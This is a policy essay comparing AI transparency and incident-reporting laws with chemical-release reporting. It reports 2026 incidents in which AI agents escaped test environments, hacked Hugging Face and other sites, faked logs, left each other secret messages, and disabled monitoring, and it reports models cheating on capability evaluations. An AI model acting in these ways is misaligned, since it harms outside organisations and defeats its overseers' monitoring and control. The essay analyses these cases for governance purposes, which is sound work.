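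Under SB 315, the auditor checks a company's procedures but doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe. If the company commits in its framework to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and summarized the result. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the test or assess whether it was difficult enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

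Even so, the audit partly solves the redaction problem, because an outside auditor can read what the company redacts from its public documents. Outsiders cannot measure whether an AI company followed its testing plan, so access to its records is probably the closest substitute for the air monitors that researchers used to check factories.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

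### Europe tells the regulator more and the public less

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though it exempts some models above that number and covers some below it. Its Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

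A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office its safety framework and, before it puts a model on the European market, a full report. The report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, the developer's analysis of the risks, its safeguards and any work by outside evaluators. It must also explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, which SB 53 does not require.

The public is entitled to much less. Developers publish summaries of the framework and the report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so they could publish neither for some models. In California the public always gets a summary, but the state has no automatic right to more detail about a released model.

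Bui concludes that the TRI probably worked mainly through regulators. This gives some support to the European approach, in which the AI Office gets detailed information and can act on it. But if the office misses something or decides not to act, outsiders may never know enough to complain. Companies that operate in both places have to satisfy both systems, and Europeans can read the California documents online.

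### Models that developers use only internally

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it *deploys* a model, which means making the model available to others for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research for months without publishing a report. The report comes too late if the model is most dangerous during that time.

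The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models, so a report tied to a model's release would not have warned Hugging Face or anyone else.

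Defenders of the law can reply that it does cover internal use. In its framework, a developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the systems that monitor it. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months.

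That reply works better for emergency planning than for public pressure. State officials might notice a worrying trend and prepare for it, but residents, investors and possible targets such as Hugging Face cannot read the summaries. Three months is also long compared with an attack that lasted less than three days.

The summaries also leave out any danger the company has not noticed, and publishing them would not fix that. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An AI law could require companies to watch their models more closely, much as the TRI made firms count their releases.

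Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53 in August 2026. The amendment would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would help developers find out what their models are doing, but it would not by itself make that information public.

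### The case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. SB 53 forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or violating their published frameworks, so the suit looks like a test of the new law.

The complaint's cover page instead cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But it also wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. Suing under SB 53 might also have been difficult because the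 state would have had to connect OpenAI's statements to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The lawsuit itself has made some information public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is OpenAI's own count of those losses of control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

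OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed out that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish them, since incident reports under the law go to the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

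### California's plans for stronger rules

By then the state was already working on changes. Newsom had signed laws to regulate AI auditors and to certify independent verification organizations, which review AI models for safety. Soon after, in September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited attempts to use AI to create bioweapons and cases of AI agents defeating companies' security, and set up a group of four experts to recommend further changes.

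The state's Government Operations Agency published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would address two weaknesses of SB 53, because companies could no longer set all of their own standards and outside scrutiny would begin before release.

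The state would license the verification organizations and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies don't choose their own. Assigning auditors would be a stronger safeguard than the Illinois rules, which limit the auditor's financial interests but let the developer choose the auditor.

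State regulators would receive the verifiers' unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. That would bring California closer to the European approach of giving the regulator the fullest information, but would make little difference to the public unless the state published some of the findings.

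Another proposal would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The concern is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Because computing power can be expressed as a number, officials could in principle compare it between companies and over time, as people do with TRI figures. The figures would not directly measure how safe the resulting models were.

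*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* also proposes more than disclosure. It would let the state limit recursive self-improvement and order the immediate shutdown of a model when there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Developers could challenge a shutdown order in court, but it would take effect first. SB 53 gives officials no comparable power, so if an internal-use summary alarmed them, they could not use that law to stop the model.

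None of these recommendations is binding until the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

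The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on using its authority to pre-empt them. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order seeking a uniform national AI policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Congress can pre-empt one, but a federal agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it.

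SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and California was planning to extend it. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum that states could exceed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has also said it would make a good national standard.

A federal law would leave the Illinois audits and New York's more detailed frameworks in place if it set only minimum requirements, but could remove them if it set a maximum. If a law setting a maximum also displaced SB 53 without a similar duty to publish, American developers could decide for themselves what to tell the public, though those that signed the European Code would still have to send full reports to the AI Office in Brussels.

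## Could dangerous AI capabilities be listed in a public register?

A chemical inventory form shows what a plant holds, how much of it and where. No state AI law creates a similar list of models and their dangerous capabilities. Transparency reports contain some of this information, but each developer publishes them on its own website. To build a common register, a legislature would have to decide what each entry describes, which developers must file, and what number they must report instead of pounds.

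### Company, model or system

Under EPCRA, a plant files the form and lists each chemical on its own line. A data center, the obvious AI equivalent of a plant, would be poorly suited to filing because it can run models from several developers, and a developer can copy a model to another site while keeping the original in place. The data center's address also gives little idea of whom the model might harm.

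*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models. American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI, so a regulator could easily find them. A company can also be dangerous in ways that no description of its models would reveal, for example if it fails to watch for insiders sabotaging its safety-critical systems.

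Their argument concerns who should have legal duties, and they accept that some of those duties might relate to particular models. A register would need to list models separately, because one entry per company would be almost useless for comparing hazards. A developer may offer both a small model that sorts email and a large one that finds security flaws. The chemical form suggests a simple solution, which is for the company to file and list each model on its own line.

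Even a model may be too broad a unit for a register entry. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers combine models with other software, and that many models do better with more computing power to work on a question. A developer might sell a chatbot that refuses hacking requests, but give its own researchers the same model with no filters and access to a command line. The two versions would pose different hazards even though their weights are identical. An entry should therefore describe the version that evaluators tested, including its tools and safeguards, much as the chemical form records how a plant stores each substance.

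### Pounds and operations

EPA sets a separate threshold for each extremely hazardous substance, but the state AI laws use the same threshold of 10^26 training operations for every model, regardless of how dangerous its capabilities are.

Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research suggesting that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, treated that threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. It soon looked very rough, because in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

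Specialized models can be dangerous at even smaller scales. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery model on their own server. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Designing a molecule is much easier than making it, but it would be odd for a register of dangerous capabilities to omit this one. The state laws would not cover such a model at any size, because they apply only to general-purpose models.

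Counting operations is also harder than weighing a drum of chemicals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It doesn't mention the computing that a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on generating data. The law applies only if the last item counts, because that raises the total from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several more questions of this kind, such as whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it. They worry that states will answer differently and that companies will exploit the gaps to stay just under the threshold.

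Still, the big advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Like the TRI trigger, it only decides who has to file, so the developer of a harmless model that meets it just fills in a form showing little danger. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, and o1-mini shows how a compute trigger can miss a capable model.

Using company size as the trigger would avoid some of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a test such as yearly spending on AI research and development. The state laws partly do this by adding a revenue test for most duties. New York originally used a compute-based definition of a large developer but replaced it with a revenue-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A revenue test would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from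 investors but sells nothing, while a spending test would catch it.

A law could also list dangerous capabilities, as EPA lists chemicals. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for this, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They would rather use regulation to gather the evidence. That seems right for deciding what triggers reporting, but the same disagreement is a reason to include test results in the register's entries, since lawmakers can't learn which capabilities matter if nobody reports the results.

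### One model, several scores

Capability scores can't be added together like chemical weights, and they are less consistent from one measurement to the next. Two tanks that each hold 10,000 pounds of chlorine hold 20,000 pounds in total, but two models that each pass 30 percent of a hacking test aren't equivalent to one that passes 60 percent. The same model can also get very different scores on what looks like the same test.

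METR, the nonprofit evaluator, publishes a measure called the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on many tasks, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

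In June 2026, METR's time horizon result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The result was lower if cheating counted as failure and higher if it counted as success. A register covering every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, would include GPT-5.6 Sol on the two higher figures but not on the lowest.

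A model that passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it hasn't shown that it can do the task. But a model that looks for such flaws may be more worrying than one that gives up, and a single score doesn't show the difference. A register could count cheats as failures and print the number of cheats next to the score.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

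A hacking test would raise the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous. Evaluators should run every model in the same harness to compare developers fairly. But to find out how much harm a model could do, they should use the best harness they can get, because a skilled attacker would. A register meant for both public pressure and emergency planning would have to publish both scores.

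### What companies must file

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The contents that the statute lists are all about the company rather than the dangers of its models: its names, offices, owners and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, and a publicly traded one only those with at least 50 percent. The company must renew the statement every year and whenever it transfers ownership of a model.

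The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets almost the same rules, except that companies renew every two years. Both states can charge $1,000 for each day that a company operates without a current statement, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed has the same requirement. A resident of either state will be able to check that a company has registered, but not which models it has or what they can do. In Illinois, a resident may be able to get the full disclosure statement through a public-records request. The law exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and unredacted audits from such requests, but doesn't name the disclosure statement. A more general exemption could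 still apply.

Both laws could allow more useful disclosure, because they require the statement to contain "all the information required by" the state agency, in a form the agency prescribes. An agency might use that power to ask for a list of models, with a range for training compute and a few test results. Developers could object that the legislature meant only administrative details, and a court might agree.

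The European Union collects much more about each model, though little of it has to be public. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the EU's computing threshold, and requires the Commission to publish a list of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This list is closer to a public register than anything in the state laws, but readers can't tell from a model's name what it can do. The Act's separate public database covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so a frontier model doesn't get an entry just because it has a dangerous capability.

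### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The public has to rely on academics for a comparison across companies in one format. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was just under 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

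These scores measure how much companies disclose and don't directly measure danger. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a model can perform well and still come from a company that reveals little about it. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its model is safer than one from Anthropic or Google, whereas a lower TRI figure at least means that fewer pounds of chemicals were reported.

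The Index is more useful for showing what a register would have to fix. Companies usually disclose that they have tested for dangerous capabilities and other risks, but often give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is, so this omission alone makes scores hard to compare.

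Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model has passed the state threshold of 10^26 operations. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 in the 2024 edition, less than a hundredth of that threshold, but gave none in 2025.

The average was 58 in 2024, but some of the apparent sharp fall in transparency comes from changes in the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. The TRI's changing list of chemicals causes a similar problem. But AI21's missing figure is a real loss of information, and Wan and colleagues found other cases in which companies had stopped disclosing information.

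The Index also suggests how companies respond to a public ranking. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports in a standard format, and on average each company published new information on almost 17 indicators. That fits the view that the TRI worked partly by making firms fill in a form. The effect may not last, though, and some important companies didn't submit a report in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see nothing to gain from a high one. If they are right, a voluntary ranking can prevent the worst secrecy without producing the detail a register needs.

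### Objections to registration

Guha and colleagues examine registration along with disclosure, licensing and auditing, and are skeptical of all four. They warn that the criteria for registration may not match risk, that agencies could face too many entries and too much evasion, and that several agencies would have to coordinate. They also think registration could undermine independent evaluation. This might happen if penalties for unregistered use, which they list among existing proposals, deterred the outside researchers who find problems that a developer missed.

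The number of entries would depend on what counts as one entry. If ten companies each registered 50 versions of their models every year, the register would gain 500 entries a year, compared with more than 21,000 sites in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Open-weight models would be much harder to keep up with, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can modify them and release a new version. A register could reasonably require an entry only from the original developer, but it would then miss any modified version that was more dangerous.

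Their broader objection is that a rule may not fit the harm it is supposed to prevent. With bioweapons, for example, it was unclear when they wrote how much language models added to what people could already find, and they showed that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers much like those chatbots gave in a widely reported study. If the main obstacle is getting laboratory equipment or materials, a register of models would list the wrong thing. Their evidence concerns the models of 2023, so it can't settle how much current models add. It does suggest that any score in the register for helping with weapons should come with a baseline showing how well people do using only the internet.

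Guha and colleagues also doubt that agencies have the technical expertise to verify what companies disclose. This seems the hardest objection to answer. An inspector can look at a tank, but someone checking a capability score has to rerun the test and needs access to the same version of the model.

### From a label to a register entry

In 2018 Sarah Holland and colleagues designed a standard "nutrition label" for AI training datasets. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and its performance under different conditions. Model cards became common, but companies choose which tests to include. Food labels, by contrast, let shoppers compare two cereals because regulators decide how to measure a serving and what counts as added sugar.

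SB 315 takes a small step toward comparable labels by requiring large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about a model more easily. Software could collect these summaries automatically. But the law doesn't prescribe common fields, so software couldn't compare the summaries if one company reported the percentage of tasks solved and another wrote only that the risk was low.

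A register entry with common fields might look like this. The developer, the model and the test are invented.

| Field | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Example Labs, owned by Example Group | To know who is responsible |
| Model | Alder 3, May version, based on Alder 2 | To see whether the entry is out of date |
| Who can use it | Staff since March, the public since May | To learn about models in internal use |
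| Training compute | Between 1 and 3 × 10^26 operations | To check that the law applies |
| Version tested | No filters, command line, 8 hours per task | To know what the score describes |
| Test and tester | Standard hacking test, second edition, run by an outside evaluator | To find other models with the same test |
| Score, standard harness | 34 of 100 tasks | To compare developers |
| Score, best harness | 52 of 100 tasks | To judge how much harm is possible |
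| Cheating | 6 more tasks passed by cheating with the standard harness, counted as failures | To redo the score under another rule |
| Overlap with training data | 2 of 100 tasks | To judge whether the score is too high |
| Company's own threshold | 60 of 100 tasks with the best harness | To see how close the model came |
| Withheld | Which tasks the model solved | To know what is missing, and why |

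Several of these fields are adapted from chemical reporting. The compute figure is a range, like the amounts on a Tier II form, so that competitors learn less from it. Some developers already publish some of the other information in system cards, including whether a model crossed one of their capability thresholds. The last field allows for withholding details that might help an attacker.

Even then, small differences between scores would mean little. If the tasks are independent, a score of 34 out of 100 has a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points. A rival model that scored 40 might be no better at hacking, so a newspaper's ranking of the two could reflect only chance. Using more tasks or publishing broad bands instead of exact scores could reduce the problem.

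Unlike a measure in pounds, the test would also have to be replaced as models improved. Once nearly every model passes, the score no longer separates them, so whoever runs the register would have to write a harder test. The new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones unless evaluators also ran some older models on the new test. Developers withdraw old models, so the law would have to make them keep a few available.

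## Is there a public register of AI incidents?

None of the state frontier AI laws creates a public register of incidents. California has required developers to report the most serious incidents since January 2026, but the reports go to a state office that keeps them confidential. Anyone can search two large databases of AI incidents, but both rely heavily on news reports. One is run by a nonprofit and the other by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. When AI agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, the public heard about it from victims, developers and journalists, not through California's reporting system.

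### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report any *critical safety incident*. The California Legislature put four things under that name:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
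- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only after it has caused harm, except in cases of deception. If a thief stole a model's weights and ran it without its safeguards, the developer would not have to report it until someone was injured or killed. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, so presumably only above $1 billion. Deception is the hardest category to judge, because the developer has to decide whether its model was being deceptive and whether that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

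Chemical law has a simpler trigger. A plant must report a release once it exceeds a fixed quantity, even if no one is exposed. The nearest AI equivalent of a chemical leak is an agent that gets out of its developer's computers and into someone else's, and SB 53 has no category for that.

The law's section on whistleblowers contains a second, broader definition. It covers stolen weights even if the theft causes only property damage, and it isn't limited to frontier models. But this definition affects only which employees have legal protection, not what companies must report.

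### Who hears about an incident, and when

A chemical plant must report a chemical release by telephone immediately. A frontier developer in California has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

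The California report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a chemical plant must send a written follow-up. SB 53 is better than EPCRA in one respect, because it has no exception for incidents that affect only people inside the company.

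Members of the public can report incidents too. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they and developers can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. A chemical plant's call at least goes to a coordinator for the area in danger, while an AI developer reports to a state office. SB 53 doesn't list hacked companies or foreign governments among those the office may share the report with. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require notice to victims, but they usually cover only certain kinds of information.

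### A yearly summary without names

SB 53 exempts individual reports from public-records requests, so the public can expect at most a summary. Beginning on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out sensitive material on much the same grounds that allow developers to redact their own documents. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the office to publish the report, though reports to a legislature usually become public.

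Totals are informative when there are many similar events, as with chemical spills. But only a handful of American companies develop frontier AI, and the reporting categories are so narrow that the office may receive few reports or none. It is also hard to keep reports anonymous with so few companies. Anyone who follows the news would recognize OpenAI in a sentence about hundreds of agents attacking a website that hosts AI models, so the office might have to count the event in a table without describing it.

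If no developer has filed a report, the first summary could correctly show zero critical safety incidents in 2026. Yet the Governor of California has referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

### Databases built from the news

The nonprofit AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and most cite news articles. Editors decide whether an event qualifies and collect the articles about it under one entry, which normally names the companies involved. The OECD's monitor relies more on software, which scans the news, picks out articles that seem to describe harm from AI, and groups those about the same event.

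The nonprofit AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). That is about 30 a month. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 over the preceding months, about ten times as many. The two databases find and define incidents differently, so neither figure shows how often AI systems go wrong. The increase since 2024 is also hard to interpret, because more people now use AI and more journalists write about it.

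Both databases are much more useful to the public than California's confidential files, because they are free to search, identify those involved, and include events in which no one died. But they are unlikely to include an event that never reaches the news. Campa found that polluting plants got more press coverage when there were more newspapers nearby, and coverage of AI incidents probably depends on similar chance factors. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can tell a reporter, but a company that notices strange activity on its server may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent.

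Press reports also leave out detail that only the developer has. OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but an editor could write only one entry from that admission, not 80 entries with dates, causes and victims.

Another weakness of counting entries is that very different events each count as one. *Profitable Panic*, a skeptical blog post about the incidents of 2026, describes a 16-year-old hiker near Vancouver who followed a descent route that Anthropic's Claude had made up. Rescuers spent three hours getting him off the mountain. A database should include this harm, but it has little in common with a coordinated attack on another company's servers. Anyone using the yearly totals would first need to sort the incidents by type and severity.

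### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest test of SB 53 so far came in July 2026. Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion into its data processing systems, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI said on July 21 that its own AI had carried out the intrusion.

The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on August 10, describes the attack. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills with safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software connecting their test environment to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Between July 9 and July 13, they carried out 17,600 hacking actions.

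Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). He was almost certainly right about the categories that require harm, since no public account of the attack mentions a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

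Deception is a closer question. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, METR published an independent report on the attack. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like using "deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and this test was designed to measure hacking.

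The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that hundreds of agents secretly coordinating an attack make a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and came nowhere near threatening 50 lives or $1 billion in property. Both arguments are reasonable, so SB 53 did not plainly require a report. But the state gave its unqualified "no" before some of the most relevant evidence was public.

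The deception category seems easy to overlook. The California Assembly paper summarizes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives a similar list. If legislators' own staff overlook the only category that can apply before anyone gets hurt, some developers may overlook it too.

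The public eventually learned a great deal about the attack, but OpenAI controlled how much, because a company that publishes voluntarily can choose which period and which questions to cover. OpenAI limited the review by METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Under EPCRA, by contrast, a plant must explain in its written follow-up what it did to contain the release.

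### Other incidents of 2026

Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI had announced one. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company then reviewed 141,000 of its test logs (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She said that in three cases a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic's models, believing they were still in an exercise, used very basic techniques to get into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic notified the organizations and disclosed the breaches publicly on July 30. SB 53 didn't require a report, since Guru's account includes no injury and no attempt by the models to deceive Anthropic.

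In early September Reuters linked OpenAI to another previously undisclosed incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 had not covered that one either. Google also confirmed an incident only after a press report. The company had no duty to report it to California unless it caused an injury or catastrophic damage, or involved serious deception of Google itself.

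In the Australian case, the length of the reporting delay depends on whether it is counted from the intrusion or from its discovery. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on September 10. *Profitable Panic* says OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, which is correct if you count from the intrusion. Counted from discovery, the delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. If a deadline counted from discovery had applied, OpenAI might have met one of 15 days but would have missed one of 72 hours.

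No California deadline clearly applied, because reading files doesn't injure anyone. A report to California would not necessarily have reached Australia. The public learned of the intrusion from news coverage, after the Australian government already knew.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was another victim that disclosed an incident itself, as Hugging Face had. It reported that OpenAI agents had made unauthorized edits on its sites and sent them millions of automated requests. It believes the requests may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata, its database of facts, in May. The foundation also said that nobody had altered content the public sees or compromised its systems.

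The event that best fits SB 53 may be one that OpenAI disclosed in early October, in which no outsider was the target. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this deceptively, and outside a test designed to provoke it, the only remaining condition is that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have concluded that it did and filed a report, or that it didn't and filed nothing. The public can't find out which, because SB 53 keeps both the existence and the contents of a report private.

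### What wider reporting would catch

California officials already want to know about more incidents than SB 53 covers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. In November, according to CalMatters, experts recommended wider reporting to government agencies and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. They also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company has kept quiet. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

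Under a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell California about the Australian intrusion by September 2, eight days before it told Australia, even if it discovered the intrusion as late as August 31. The deadline would have helped Hugging Face less, because that attack was over before OpenAI knew about it.

A quick first report may also be wrong, because two days after an agent escapes, the developer may not know how it got out or what else it accessed. California could require a follow-up report, as chemical law does.

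The harder problem is deciding which incidents to include. OpenAI's August proposal, which concerns breaches that could expose another organization's confidential information, would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and probably the one at the Medicare portal. It might not cover the hijacking of a website that stored nothing secret, and it would not cover the flood of requests to Wikimedia. A broader rule might cover any case in which an agent uses or changes a computer system that its developer has no permission to use or change. But agents visit websites constantly, and some visits will break a site's terms of use in trivial ways, so the rule would need a minimum incident size, like the reportable quantity for a chemical spill.

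Without one, the office could receive more reports than it can handle. If every loss of control counted, OpenAI's testing alone would have produced at least 80 reports. Ziosi and her coauthors write that how to sort incoming information about incidents is one of the choices that will shape California's system for years. They also conclude that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It evidently didn't receive enough in 2026.

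The November proposals would mostly help officials. CalMatters says the wider reports would go to government agencies, and it mentions no plan to make them public. Legislators could start introducing bills on December 7, so they still have time to add a public version of the reports.

### What the lawsuit has brought out

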